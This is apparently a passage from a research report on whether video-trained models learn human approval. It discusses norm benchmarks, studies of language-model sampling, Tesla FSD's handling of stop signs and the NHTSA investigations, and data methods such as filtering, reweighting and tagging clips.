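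When models also had to explain their answers, they described spoken evidence better than gestures, expressions and distance. On a five-point scale, where 3 means naming the right cues without interpreting them, the models averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 for visual evidence on the American clips. These averages include only the items where the model had chosen the right label. The reaction cues in street and shop footage are mostly visual, so a model could label a scene correctly while missing most of the cues in a silent video.

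The task is a limited test of whether a model has learned what people approve of, because the question states the norm and the model only has to compare the behavior with a written rule. A model told that customers must pay for grapes before eating them could recognize a violation without having learned that people disapprove of it.

### What language contributes to these scores

The models tested in both benchmarks learned from huge amounts of text as well as images or video, and developers tuned many of them with human feedback. People often write about how others should behave, in advice columns, reviews, complaints and rule books. A model might therefore translate a scene into words and apply what it learned from text. EgoNormia offers some support for this, because the language model o3-mini scored 41.5% from a written description of each scene, slightly more than GPT-4o scored from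 the video.

Language models have enough general knowledge of manners to recognize disapproved conduct. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behavior with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate the scenarios were, collecting about 40 ratings for each, and asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any human participant, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them.

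The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each person gave a personal rating while the models estimated the group's average. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 out of 9 for reading in church, while people gave it 6.43. The model's estimate may have reflected reading a novel, while the raters may have had a hymn book in mind. Strimling and colleagues conclude that a sophisticated model of norms can emerge from text alone, though some of the models they tested had also learned from images. What matters for this report is that the models could answer without seeing any footage of the scenarios.

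A score on EgoNormia or VideoNorms, high or low, therefore can't show whether video taught a model what people approve of. A model that scores low may still have learned something from footage that it can't put into words.

### A test with a model trained on video alone

A better test would start with a model trained only on video. The encoder of V-JEPA 2, which learned by filling in hidden parts of internet clips, would be a reasonable candidate. A strict version would also remove speech and blur subtitles and signs, because shops and streets are full of written rules such as "No entry". Ideally, it would use footage collected without searching by title.

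The researchers would next ask a specific group, such as shoppers in one city, whether they approve of the conduct in a few thousand other clips. They would then freeze the model, train a probe on some of these answers to predict approval from the model's internal activations, and test it on the rest.

The choice of clips would matter more than the probe. Suppose that 90% of the common conduct in the clips is approved and 90% of the rare conduct is disapproved. A probe that detected only frequency would then be right 90% of the time. The researchers would need equal numbers of clips showing common approved, common disapproved, rare approved and rare disapproved conduct, so that this probe would be right only half the time. They would have to balance loudness, camera style and genre in the same way. They should also end each clip before anyone reacts, or the probe might just detect shouting.

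The researchers should then test the probe on kinds of conduct absent from its training. If a probe fitted to clips from shops also worked on clips of drivers, the model would presumably represent something more general than a list of things that happen in shops. The researchers could also repeat the procedure with an untrained network and with a model trained on footage with all the reactions cut out. If the ordinary model did much better than both, that would be good evidence that it had learned about approval from people's reactions.

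Because a probe learns from explicit labels, a successful one could show that the model's activations contain information about approval, but not that this information has any special role in the model. A failed probe would also be ambiguous, since the information might be there in a form that a small classifier can't read.

The *Oops!* experiments with unlabeled fail videos come fairly close to this design, but they tested for intention rather than approval. The video-only condition in VideoNorms is not as close to the design as it sounds, because InternVL3.5 includes a language model, and removing a clip's transcript doesn't remove what the model had already learned from text.

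A model without language can't answer questions, so to test the other abilities, the researchers could compare the reactions it predicts after different kinds of conduct. They could then attach a policy that samples from its predictions and count the policy's violations. If the probe worked well and the policy still committed violations as often as the people in the footage, the model would seem to recognize disapproved conduct without avoiding it, like the simulated customer who looks around and then eats a grape.

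### Whether language models drift from the average toward the ideal

Some evidence from language models seems to contradict the claim that a predictor reproduces frequencies. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) argue that when a language model picks an example of something, it tends to choose one between the usual and the ideal. If predictive training alone produced this tendency, a model trained on video might avoid some disapproved conduct without any labels.

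For each of 500 quantities, the researchers asked models separately for the average number, the ideal number, and the number without specifying either. For television, the last question was "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" They treated the answer as a sample and checked whether it fell on the same side of the average as the ideal. GPT-4 gave usable answers for 444 quantities, and its sample fell on the same side as the ideal for 304 of them, or 68%, compared with about half expected by chance.

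They also compared base models, which were trained only to predict text, with versions that developers later tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations.

| Model | Base: samples on the ideal side | Tuned: samples on the ideal side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73% | 78% |

Every base model scored above 50%, although the smallest model's result could have been due to chance. Tuning raised the score in every case. Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the tendency seems to begin in predictive training and that tuning strengthens it. They leave open where the ideals come from.

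There are reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The study began with a smaller set of 36 quantities borrowed from research on people, and GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side for 24 of them. But two-thirds of the samples were between 2.5 and 4, whatever the quantity. GPT-4 supposedly gave 3.2 hours for a night's sleep and 3.7 for the number of calories a person eats in a day, neither of which can be a sensible answer. When the average is large and the ideal is zero, as with dollars cheated on taxes, any small number counts as drift toward the ideal. The larger set may not have this fault, but its result would be more convincing if its individual samples were as easy to inspect.

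Skewed quantities cause another problem. Most people get no parking tickets in a given year, while a few get many, so the most common number is below the average. The ideal number is also below the average, so a model that always gave the most common number would err toward the ideal even if ideals had no influence on it. This can't explain a shift toward the ideal for quantities like exercise, where the ideal is above the average, so it would help to see separate results for quantities with ideals above and below the average.

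The experiment with an invented hobby avoids both problems. The researchers told GPT-4 about "glubbing" and listed the hours 100 people spent on it, drawn from a symmetric distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. In one version more glubbing earned better grades, in another less glubbing earned better grades, and in a control version the best grades went to numbers near the mean. The model then either estimated the average or picked a sample, 100 times for each version.

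| Best grades went to | Average the model estimated | Mean of the model's samples |
|---|---|---|
| High numbers | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low numbers | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Numbers near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 estimated the average correctly each time, so its samples didn't shift because it misjudged how much people glub. It also didn't just choose the best-graded number, since about five of the hundred values would have been below 20, far lower than its typical pick. Other models behaved less consistently. Mixtral's samples moved slightly upward when low numbers had the best grades.

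The grades in this experiment are explicit labels. When the researchers left them out or assigned them at random, the samples showed no significant shift. The experiment shows that a language model may act on labels in its prompt without being told to. For video, this suggests that a small amount of labeling could affect behavior more than a developer intended. The experiment gives no reason to expect a shift toward approved conduct when the labels are missing.

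The results for real quantities may reflect how often values appear in the training text, even though those prompts contained no grades. That text includes a great deal of advice. People write "eight hours of sleep" far more often as a recommendation than as a record of last night, so eight may be more common in text than in life. A base model that drifted toward eight would then be reproducing its frequency in the data, as a good predictor should. Video could have a similar effect where people film recommended behavior. Cooking tutorials, for instance, presumably show more handwashing than happens in home kitchens. Prank channels would instead shift a model toward disapproved behavior.

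The drift also follows the model's own ideals, which can differ from people's. Across the 36 quantities, GPT-4's drift had almost no correlation in size and direction with the human participants' drift (−0.02), although the strange samples make that figure hard to interpret. In a case study with less erratic numbers, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times from lists of symptoms. Its estimates fell on the ideal side of the average for 26 of 35 lists, and the ideal was usually a shorter recovery. A hospital that used these estimates to plan capacity could therefore run out of beds.

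### Models that can describe frequencies but not reproduce them

The drift study treats a model's answer as a draw from a range of possible answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that tuned models hardly make such draws. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

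The team measured the gap between the requested and actual frequencies with total variation distance, which is 0 when the two match and 1 when they do not overlap. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it produced one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the frequencies. Instructing it to reason step by step reduced the 0.52 only to 0.43.

Base models did better, though not well.

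| Model | Base: distance from target | Tuned: distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In another family of models, OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. But a version of Qwen2.5 given extra predictive training on non-instruction data, much of it code, stayed close to its base model, at 0.17. So tuning seems responsible for much of the failure, though even the base models missed the more complicated targets by a wide margin.

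This finding affects how to read the drift study. If a tuned model gives nearly the same number every time, sampling from it mostly shows its most likely answer. For parking tickets and other lopsided quantities, an answer near the usual number would look like drift toward the ideal. That might explain part of the increase after tuning, but it would not explain the glubbing results, where the distribution was symmetric and the samples moved when only the grades changed.

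Jang and colleagues also provide a clear case of a model that correctly reports a frequency but doesn't act on it. That differs from failing to act on a judgment about what is right. Their experiments concern short answers from language models, so they don't show how a policy trained on video would behave. A video generator that starts from random noise has a separate source of variety. A model trained only to predict footage also hasn't been tuned to follow instructions, so it is more like the base models, which reproduce the frequencies they have learned at least roughly.

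When the researchers changed the request to 30% A and 70% B, GPT-4o switched from A to B, so with two unequal options it gave whichever was more common. If developers tuned a video-trained driving policy and it collapsed in the same way, it would never make an illegal turn that 30% of the drivers in its footage made, but it would make the turn every time if 70% of them did.

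## Stop signs and conduct that is common but forbidden

If Tesla's figures are right, a driving policy that always did what most drivers do would roll through almost every stop sign. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software. During the drive, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited data Tesla had analyzed and said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

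Better recording would correct the excess of shop pranks, but it would not help with stop signs. If a fleet of cars recorded every approach to a stop sign, however the driver behaved, all the selection weights would be equal and full stops would make up 0.5% of the data, as they do in real driving. A policy that picks actions in proportion to their frequency would come to a full stop at about one sign in 200. A policy that always picks the most common action might never stop at an empty junction.

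Drivers presumably stop more often when another car has priority or a police car is parked nearby. An accurate model could learn both patterns, and a policy that copied them would obey the law mainly when it had to wait anyway or when the police were watching.

Even with the special training, the car in the livestream slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Musk also had to intervene when it almost ran a red light. This was a single drive with an unreleased version, so it is weak evidence of how FSD behaves now.

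### What counts as a full stop

The 0.5% figure is surprisingly low, and Kothari's account of the drive doesn't include Tesla's definition of a stop. US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop at the line or before the crosswalk but set no minimum time, though some driving instructors recommend three seconds. The definition can change the result greatly, as an invented example of 1,000 drivers shows.

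| What the driver did | Drivers | Full stops, if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the line for at least three seconds | 5 | 0.5% |
| Stopped before the line for less than three seconds | 95 | 10% |
| Stopped, but past the line | 100 | 20% |
| Slowed to under 1 mph | 150 | 35% |
| Rolled through at 1 to 5 mph | 450 | – |
| Went through faster than 5 mph | 200 | – |

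Traffic researchers have generally reported more full stops than Elluswamy did, though roadside counts vary a lot between junctions. Different definitions of a full stop may explain part of the difference. A roadside observer would struggle to tell a car moving at half a mile per hour from a stationary one, but the car's sensors can. The observer might therefore report that 35% of drivers stop fully, when a strict reading of the car's data puts the figure for the same drivers at 0.5%.

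The measured rate of full stops also depends on which junctions are chosen. Drivers who have to wait for cross traffic will stop whether or not they care about the sign, so full stops should be more common at busy junctions than at quiet ones. If Tesla's data came from its customers' cars, those customers may also differ from drivers in general.

Even under the loosest definition in the table, 65% of drivers fail to stop, so a policy that copied the majority would still break the law.

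### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Tesla's earlier software also rolled through stop signs, but it did so because engineers had programmed it to. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars over this feature, which was part of a test version of FSD. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After meetings with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes connected with the feature.

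A programmed rolling stop is fairly easy to remove because somebody can find the instruction and switch it off. According to Musk, version 11 of FSD had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, and version 12 had essentially none. Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, so to correct a failure to stop, Tesla had to change what the network learned.

The programmed version also had written conditions for rolling through, so a regulator could read them and object. Many human drivers roll through only after looking both ways, but cameras that face the road don't record the glance. A network trained on that footage could learn that drivers roll when a junction looks empty, without learning how carefully they checked.

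People decided how both Tesla systems should handle stop signs, and neither system learned the legal requirement from watching traffic. Tesla's engineers first wrote a rule that permitted rolling stops, and the regulator objected. For version 12, Tesla trained the system to stop fully because regulators required it.

### How Tesla chose what to imitate

Tesla trained version 12 on selected clips of its customers' driving rather than a random sample. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* relays the account in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. By early 2023 the network had analyzed 10 million video clips from the best drivers Tesla could find in its data. Staff in Buffalo, New York, reviewed the footage, and Musk told them to train the system on what "a five-star Uber driver would do." The network reportedly needed more than a million clips before it began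 to perform well.

Choosing clips this way is a form of explicit labeling, as is hand-picking robot demonstrations, because a reviewer who rejects a clip over how the person drove is judging the conduct. The network can then learn by simple imitation, but only from clips that passed this review.

It is less clear whose approval the label records. Passengers rate Uber drivers, and a passenger in a hurry may not mind a gentle roll through an empty junction, or may even prefer it to a hard stop. Reviewers who followed Musk's instruction could therefore have removed jerky and aggressive driving while keeping most of the rolling stops. That would help explain why Tesla needed special training for stop signs in addition to the selection, although Isaacson doesn't make that connection in the account Teslarati relays.

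Reviewers would need a strong preference to select for full stops specifically. If 0.5% of approaches end in a full stop, there are 199 rolling stops for each one. For full stops to make up 90% of the training examples, reviewers would have to be about 1,800 times (9 × 199) as likely to keep a full stop as a rolling one. A company with millions of cars could probably find enough clips of full stops, but reviewers who merely preferred careful drivers would not come close to that ratio.

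Tesla describes a similar process in *Article 39*, its 2026 request for European approval, which is named after the European procedure for approving technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Tesla says the network learns behaviors that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", so a person or program has to decide which driving qualifies. Tesla also presents good handling of "traffic rules and signals" as a natural emergent property of this learning.

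That is hard to reconcile with Musk's remark about stop signs. If obedience had emerged from imitation in 2023, Tesla would not have needed to train it separately. But Tesla's methods may have changed in the three years between the two statements. A network could also learn most traffic rules by copying good drivers but miss those that even good drivers ignore. Good drivers nearly always stop at red lights, for example, so selected footage should teach that rule much better than the one about stop signs.

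People also judge FSD's own driving after its release. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former engineer for an investigation that Carrier Management carried in 2026. The labelers annotated good and bad driving in clips from customers' cars and passed problems on to engineers. Four former employees said that Tesla's leaders often started new labeling projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Five said that clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as low priority. Reuters didn't see the videos and relied on the workers' descriptions. If those descriptions are accurate, Tesla's labels partly reflect which violations cause public embarrassment.

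### The federal investigation into traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents. Fourteen were crashes or fires, and 23 people were injured, but nobody died.

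Most of the reports concern one of two kinds of violation. In the first, cars drove into junctions against a red light or failed to stay stopped at one. NHTSA had 18 complaints and a media report about this, and six reports of crashes, four of which caused injuries. In the second, cars entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. NHTSA counted 18 complaints, two media reports and two reports that Tesla had filed under a federal crash-reporting order. A smaller number describe cars that went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from through lanes.

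By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under the crash-reporting order. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA also listed violations at railroad crossings as part of the alleged defect. It asked for a timeline of every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the system had perceived and what it planned to do.

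Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that in January the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand. The records came from a keyword search and many were unrelated to any violation, so the number is not a count of offenses. In a March 2026 memo with the same title, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 17 to finish sending the crash details.

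As of September 2, 2026, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's Chinese news article *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The article cites about 80 reported violations. A separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility moved to the more advanced engineering stage in March.

These documents don't show that imitating human drivers caused the violations. The opening document doesn't name a cause or mention imitation, and the December letter asks Tesla to identify the causes. The pattern of incidents also doesn't fit a simple copying explanation very well, because people often roll through stop signs but seldom drive into oncoming lanes. Training data selected for good driving should contain even fewer examples of driving into oncoming lanes.

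Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. That suggests something about the junction, such as the position of the signals, caused the errors. At least some cars in the red-light crashes had come to a complete stop before moving off. Sina reports that investigators took this as a sign that the system had made bad decisions rather than failed to detect the light, but that conclusion isn't in NHTSA's document opening the investigation.

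Imitation could still have contributed indirectly. Drivers often set off when the cars beside them do, because the lights for adjacent lanes usually change together. A network that learned to do the same could run a red light when only the next lane had a green arrow, even if no driver in the training footage had done so. The timelines NHTSA requested could help test this by showing whether a car had correctly identified the red light before it moved. A stronger test would be to retrain the network on different footage and see whether the violations stopped.

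The reports are also a poor guide to how often each violation happens. Owners probably complain when FSD does something that alarms them, such as turning into oncoming traffic. They have less reason to report a slow roll through an empty junction, especially if they drive that way themselves. So the absence of stop-sign violations from the two main groups doesn't show that FSD always stops at stop signs.

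In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing the other car's 82-year-old driver. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man, record confirms* (Lambert, 2026) matches the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that the car's driver assistance was on. Tesla redacted part of the report, so it isn't clear whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. The report doesn't show why the car failed to stop, so it isn't evidence about imitation.

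### Matching traffic or following the law

Tesla openly argues for matching other drivers in at least one case. In its European filing, it asks for permission to let FSD "drive the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions" even when this is above the speed limit. If everyone else is doing 58 mph in a 50 mph zone, a car that keeps to 50 forces others to brake or overtake. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign may rear-end it if it stops. On this view, other people are safest around a car that behaves as they expect, and their own driving shows what they consider reasonable.

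Tesla supports the request with 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This is decent evidence that FSD was keeping up with traffic rather than outpacing it. But it doesn't show that keeping up was safer than obeying the limit, which would require a comparison with similar trips at the legal speed.

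The filing also reports fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of speeding or rolling stops. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, congestion or time of day, all of which may affect when people turn FSD on.

Those who favor the legal standard can argue that if a car speeds to match traffic, the person behind the wheel gets the ticket. NHTSA says in its opening document that a person using FSD remains fully responsible for complying with traffic laws. A rule also gives engineers and regulators something definite to test, whereas the normal speed of traffic changes from minute to minute and can rise if many automated cars follow one another.

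The people at risk may also not be the ones whose behavior sets the norm. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petition involves an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of them crashes. NHTSA began evaluating it in October and has not yet decided whether to grant it. If most drivers speed past a school, a car that matched them would fit in with traffic, but the children crossing the road and their parents had no part in setting that speed.

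I would not treat this as a choice between two complete rulebooks.

Even someone who prefers the legal standard would probably let a car cross a painted line to get around debris. Tesla's engineers showed Musk a car doing this in a demonstration with trash bins and upturned traffic cones. Few people who favor matching traffic would want a car to run a red light because many other drivers did. The disagreement is mostly about violations that are common and usually harmless, such as rolling stops.

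### When drivers and the law disagree

Elluswamy's figure describes what drivers do, which is not necessarily what they approve of. Drivers may roll through stop signs and resent it when others do. The table below separates what drivers approve of from what the law allows. The entries for drivers are plausible guesses, not survey results.

| Conduct | Other drivers | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling slowly through an empty junction with a stop sign | Many tolerate it | Forbids it |
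| Halting for three seconds at the same junction with a queue behind | Some resent it | Permits it |
| Keeping up with traffic slightly above the speed limit | Many approve | Forbids it |
| Driving through a red light into cross traffic | Nearly all condemn it | Forbids it |

The earlier grid of common and rare conduct classed rolling through a stop sign, like littering, as common but disapproved. That is correct if disapproved means illegal, but other drivers at a quiet junction might not disapprove of it.

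The law can also change while people's behavior stays the same. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982. A clip of a cyclist rolling carefully through an empty junction there shows legal conduct, but an identical clip from a state without such a law shows a violation. A model that saw only the junction and the cyclist could not distinguish the two. According to Teslarati, Isaacson mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs. If regulators permitted this, the same driving would become acceptable.

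Reactions in the footage would mostly show what other drivers think. If people honk at a car that waits too long at an empty junction but don't honk at one that rolls through, a model that treated honks as disapproval would learn that stopping is wrong. A police stop is better evidence of what the law requires, but officers pull over only a tiny fraction of the drivers who roll through stop signs.

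## Ways to supply the missing information about approval

When most drivers in the footage roll through stop signs, a developer who wants a car to stop has to add information from another source. The table lists the main ways to do this, and its last column shows whether each method uses an explicit label.

| Method | What it adds | Who supplies it | Main cost | Explicit label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
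| Filtering for usable footage | Which clips are relevant and clear | Developers and their software | Review time | No |
| Filtering for conduct | Which clips show acceptable behavior | Reviewers or a classifier | Checking every clip, and losing the violations | Yes |
| Purpose-made footage | Examples of wanted behavior, or staged mistakes with corrections | Demonstrators or an expert | Recording time | Usually |
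| Reweighting by selection | How likely each clip was to reach the dataset | Outside surveys or complete recordings | Unstable estimates | No |
| Quality tags | A score for each clip | Reviewers or a scoring program | Scoring the whole dataset | Yes, if the score judges conduct |
| Rules and rewards | What is forbidden or wanted | Lawmakers and engineers | Writing the rules and detecting when they apply | Yes |
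| Steering at generation | A formula for the wanted plan | Engineers | Extra computation at each use | Yes, though only after training |

### Filtering

Many of the filters that developers apply to video have nothing to do with conduct, though deleting clips of unwanted conduct seems like the simplest remedy. Gao and colleagues cut 15 hours of irrelevant content from Vista's YouTube driving video, less than 1% of the total. They later collected judgments about conduct by asking people to compare Vista's videos with those of other models and consider whether the vehicles followed traffic rules. They used those answers to evaluate the finished model, not to train it.

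Deng and Zhou (2026), in *HumanNet*, used more elaborate filters to collect a million hours of video of human activity. They searched video platforms and the web with a growing list of keywords, and added existing datasets and their own recordings. They then removed duplicates and clips with severe blur, blocked views or a static picture, and kept clips with visible, meaningful human action. They also reviewed the material for privacy and safety. The safety review may exclude some harmful conduct, which would make it a limited kind of explicit label, but a clip of someone eating a grape without paying would presumably pass.

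Much of the behavior that people approve of consists of not doing something, such as waiting in line, standing at a red light or walking past the grapes. Deng and Zhou exclude video in which human motion is incidental, so a clip of a man waiting at a crossing may be less likely to be kept than one of a man dashing across it. In that case, the preference for visible action would unintentionally lower the selection weight of compliance. Deng and Zhou warn that the collection may favor certain regions, occupations and household routines, and that its size could hide these gaps.

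Somebody has to decide which conduct is wrong before a filter can remove clips of it. Suppose a filter is applied to clips from the shop where 20% of customers eat a grape without paying, and it removes 90% of the clips of grape eating and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Grape eating then falls to 2.6% of the remaining clips, and a policy that copies them in proportion would eat a grape about once in 40 visits instead of once in five.

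The same approach works much less well when the approved conduct is rare. If 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop, 100,000 approaches to a stop sign include 500 full stops and 99,500 rolling stops. A filter that kept every full stop and mistakenly let through 1% of the rolling stops would keep 995 of them, so two-thirds of the remaining clips would show a violation. People could check those 1,495 clips by hand, which is far less work than checking all 100,000, but the developer would have to know that the first filter had left so many violations.

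Removing violations from the training video also removes their consequences. If the video never shows a customer eating a grape, it also never shows an employee coming over to complain. The CROWD dashcam collection excludes crashes and police stops, so it lacks similar information. This loss may not matter much for a policy that only copies honest customers, but it matters for a planner, which has to compare possible actions, including bad ones.

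*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a planner can be dangerous. A planner chooses the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. If competent drivers never pull out late in front of a truck, the model has no evidence of how badly this ends and may greatly overestimate its value. Deleting the bad examples could therefore make a planner more likely to choose a bad action.

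### Footage made for the purpose

Developers can also record the behavior they want. This takes a lot of people's time, so robot researchers would like to replace some of these recordings with everyday video. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* with 532 cooking videos from an existing research collection. They used these as a stand-in for internet video because several cameras had filmed each scene, which let them work out accurate hand positions for 28 hours of footage.

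The team trained robot policies on the cooking videos together with robot demonstrations of six tasks, such as stacking and pouring. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, adding the cooking videos raised the average success rate from 12.0% to 41.7%. With 500 per task, it raised the rate from 53.6% to 66.1%. Real internet video would probably help less, because most of it comes from a single camera. When software estimated the hand positions from one camera, the success rate with 150 robot demonstrations per task was only 24.7%.

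The robot demonstrations showed which task the designers wanted, and the cooking videos improved how well the robot moved. The team drew equal numbers of examples from each source during training, which gave the smaller robot collection more influence than its size alone would have given it. This suggests a fairly cheap way to train a robot, in which a few hand-picked demonstrations determine what it does and a large amount of unlabeled video makes it more skillful. But the team did not test whether unwanted habits in the human video would carry over to the robot, and people cooking for a research project are unlikely to show many.

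Qu and colleagues deliberately generated footage of driving mistakes in a simulator. They recorded poorly trained agents making errors, and they briefly forced an expert agent to do the opposite of what it had chosen, for example by keeping the throttle on when it would have braked. Each run continued until the simulator ended it, so the recordings include collisions and red-light violations as well as the moments that led to them.

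At every step, the expert also recorded what it would have done and how good or bad the situation was. The world model learns from the recorded driving what happens when a car brakes too late, and the policy learns from the expert's notes that it should have braked earlier. A developer who keeps both records can show violations and still discourage them.

SAFER completed an average of 95% of each route in the CARLA simulator, the best result among the methods compared. Its input was an overhead view of the simulated streets with the positions of other road users already marked, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would drive using camera images.

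The corrections are explicit labels, even though they came from a machine expert, which had learned to drive from a reward that people designed. In CARLA, the team's reward sets a desired speed that falls toward zero as the car approaches a pedestrian, a red light or a stop sign. The equivalent for shops would be to have actors stage pranks on consenting victims while a reviewer notes what the prankster should have done instead.

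### Reweighting by the chance of being recorded

A developer who knows how likely people were to record each kind of conduct can correct for it without deleting anything. The share of conduct c in the data is proportional to L(c) · w(c), its share in life times its selection weight. Giving each clip a training weight of

v(c) = 1 / w(c)

cancels the selection weight and leaves L(c). During training, the program multiplies the loss on each clip by v(c) and divides the total by the sum of the weights.

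For the chain of shops, each of the 50 prank clips gets a weight of 2, and each of the 10 or so ordinary clips gets a weight of 100,000. The pranks then count as 100 visits and the ordinary clips as about 1,000,000, so the weighted share of pranks is 0.01%, the same as their share of actual visits to the shops.

The average is now right, but almost everything the model learns about normal shopping rests on ten clips. A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

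n = (Σ v)² / Σ v²

which gives the number of equally weighted clips that would be about as informative. For these 60 clips it is almost exactly 10.

Suppose that a customer helps a stranger reach a high shelf on one visit in 1,000, and that people post these visits as rarely as any other ordinary visit. The chain has 1,000 such visits, but the chance that even one appears online is about 1%. In 99 datasets out of 100, no clip would show anyone helping. In the other, a single clip with a weight of 100,000 would make helping appear to happen on 9% of visits, about 90 times the true rate. The estimates are roughly right when averaged across many datasets, but a developer has only one dataset.

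Capping the weights makes training steadier but leaves some of the skew. If no clip could count for more than 15 times as much as a prank clip, the ten ordinary clips would count as 150 and the pranks as 50. Pranks would then make up 25% of the weighted total, down from 83% but still far above 0.01%.

Reweighting cannot restore conduct that nobody recorded, because there is no clip to reweight. The conduct's selection weight is also zero, so the formula would divide by zero. A model may still generalize from similar conduct, but the dataset itself provides no way to correct for the omission.

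The developer also has to estimate the selection weights, which nobody appears to have measured for pranks. If the estimate for one kind of conduct is ten times too high, its corrected odds will be ten times too low.

This kind of reweighting still counts as learning without explicit labels, because the weights describe how people film and share video. For the same reason, it adds no information about approval. Even perfect weights would only make rolling stops as common in the data as they are on the road.

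### Extra weight for braking and red lights

A developer can instead choose weights that emphasize important conduct, regardless of how common it is. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) does this with recordings of real driving. Most moments show a car moving at a nearly constant speed. Only about 1.5% show hard braking, and 2.8% show a car pulling away from rest, so a model can get a good average score while handling both badly.

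The team's program weights each example by how the recorded driver moved over the next five seconds, so nobody has to label anything by hand. If the driver braked, slowed sharply or pulled away, the example gets extra weight, up to 15 times the normal amount. The program then rescales the weights to average one, which keeps the total loss from growing.

The team also made the model predict the color of the relevant traffic light and the position of the stop line. The car's existing perception software provided the correct answers. These annotations describe the scene without judging the driver, so they are not explicit labels in the sense used here.

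| | Standard training | Light and line predictions | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path crosses the line at a red light | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Planned path stops at a green light | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |

The model crossed the line at red slightly less often and stopped at green slightly more often, so part of the change may be extra caution. The team didn't report these three measures for reweighting alone. Adding the weights to the other change didn't change the red-light figure but reduced the speed error.

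The tests compare the model with the recorded driver, so crossing the line at a red light counts as an error only if the human driver stayed behind it. This works reasonably well at red lights, where most drivers stop, but would work poorly at stop signs. The weights have a similar limitation. A driver who slows from 30 mph to 5 mph and rolls through a stop sign triggers the extra weight for slowing down, just as a driver who stops does, so training would emphasize the violation.

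Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce behavior missing from the recordings, and they present it as an addition to choosing data carefully. They tested only planned paths and didn't let the model drive.

### Tagging clips and asking for the good kind

A developer can tag each clip, for example as "good" or "bad", instead of removing the bad ones. During training, the model learns what usually happens under each tag. When the model is in use, the developer always supplies the "good" tag.

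By Bayes' rule, the conduct that a well-trained model then predicts is

D(c | x, good) = D(c | x) · P(good | c, x) / P(good | x)

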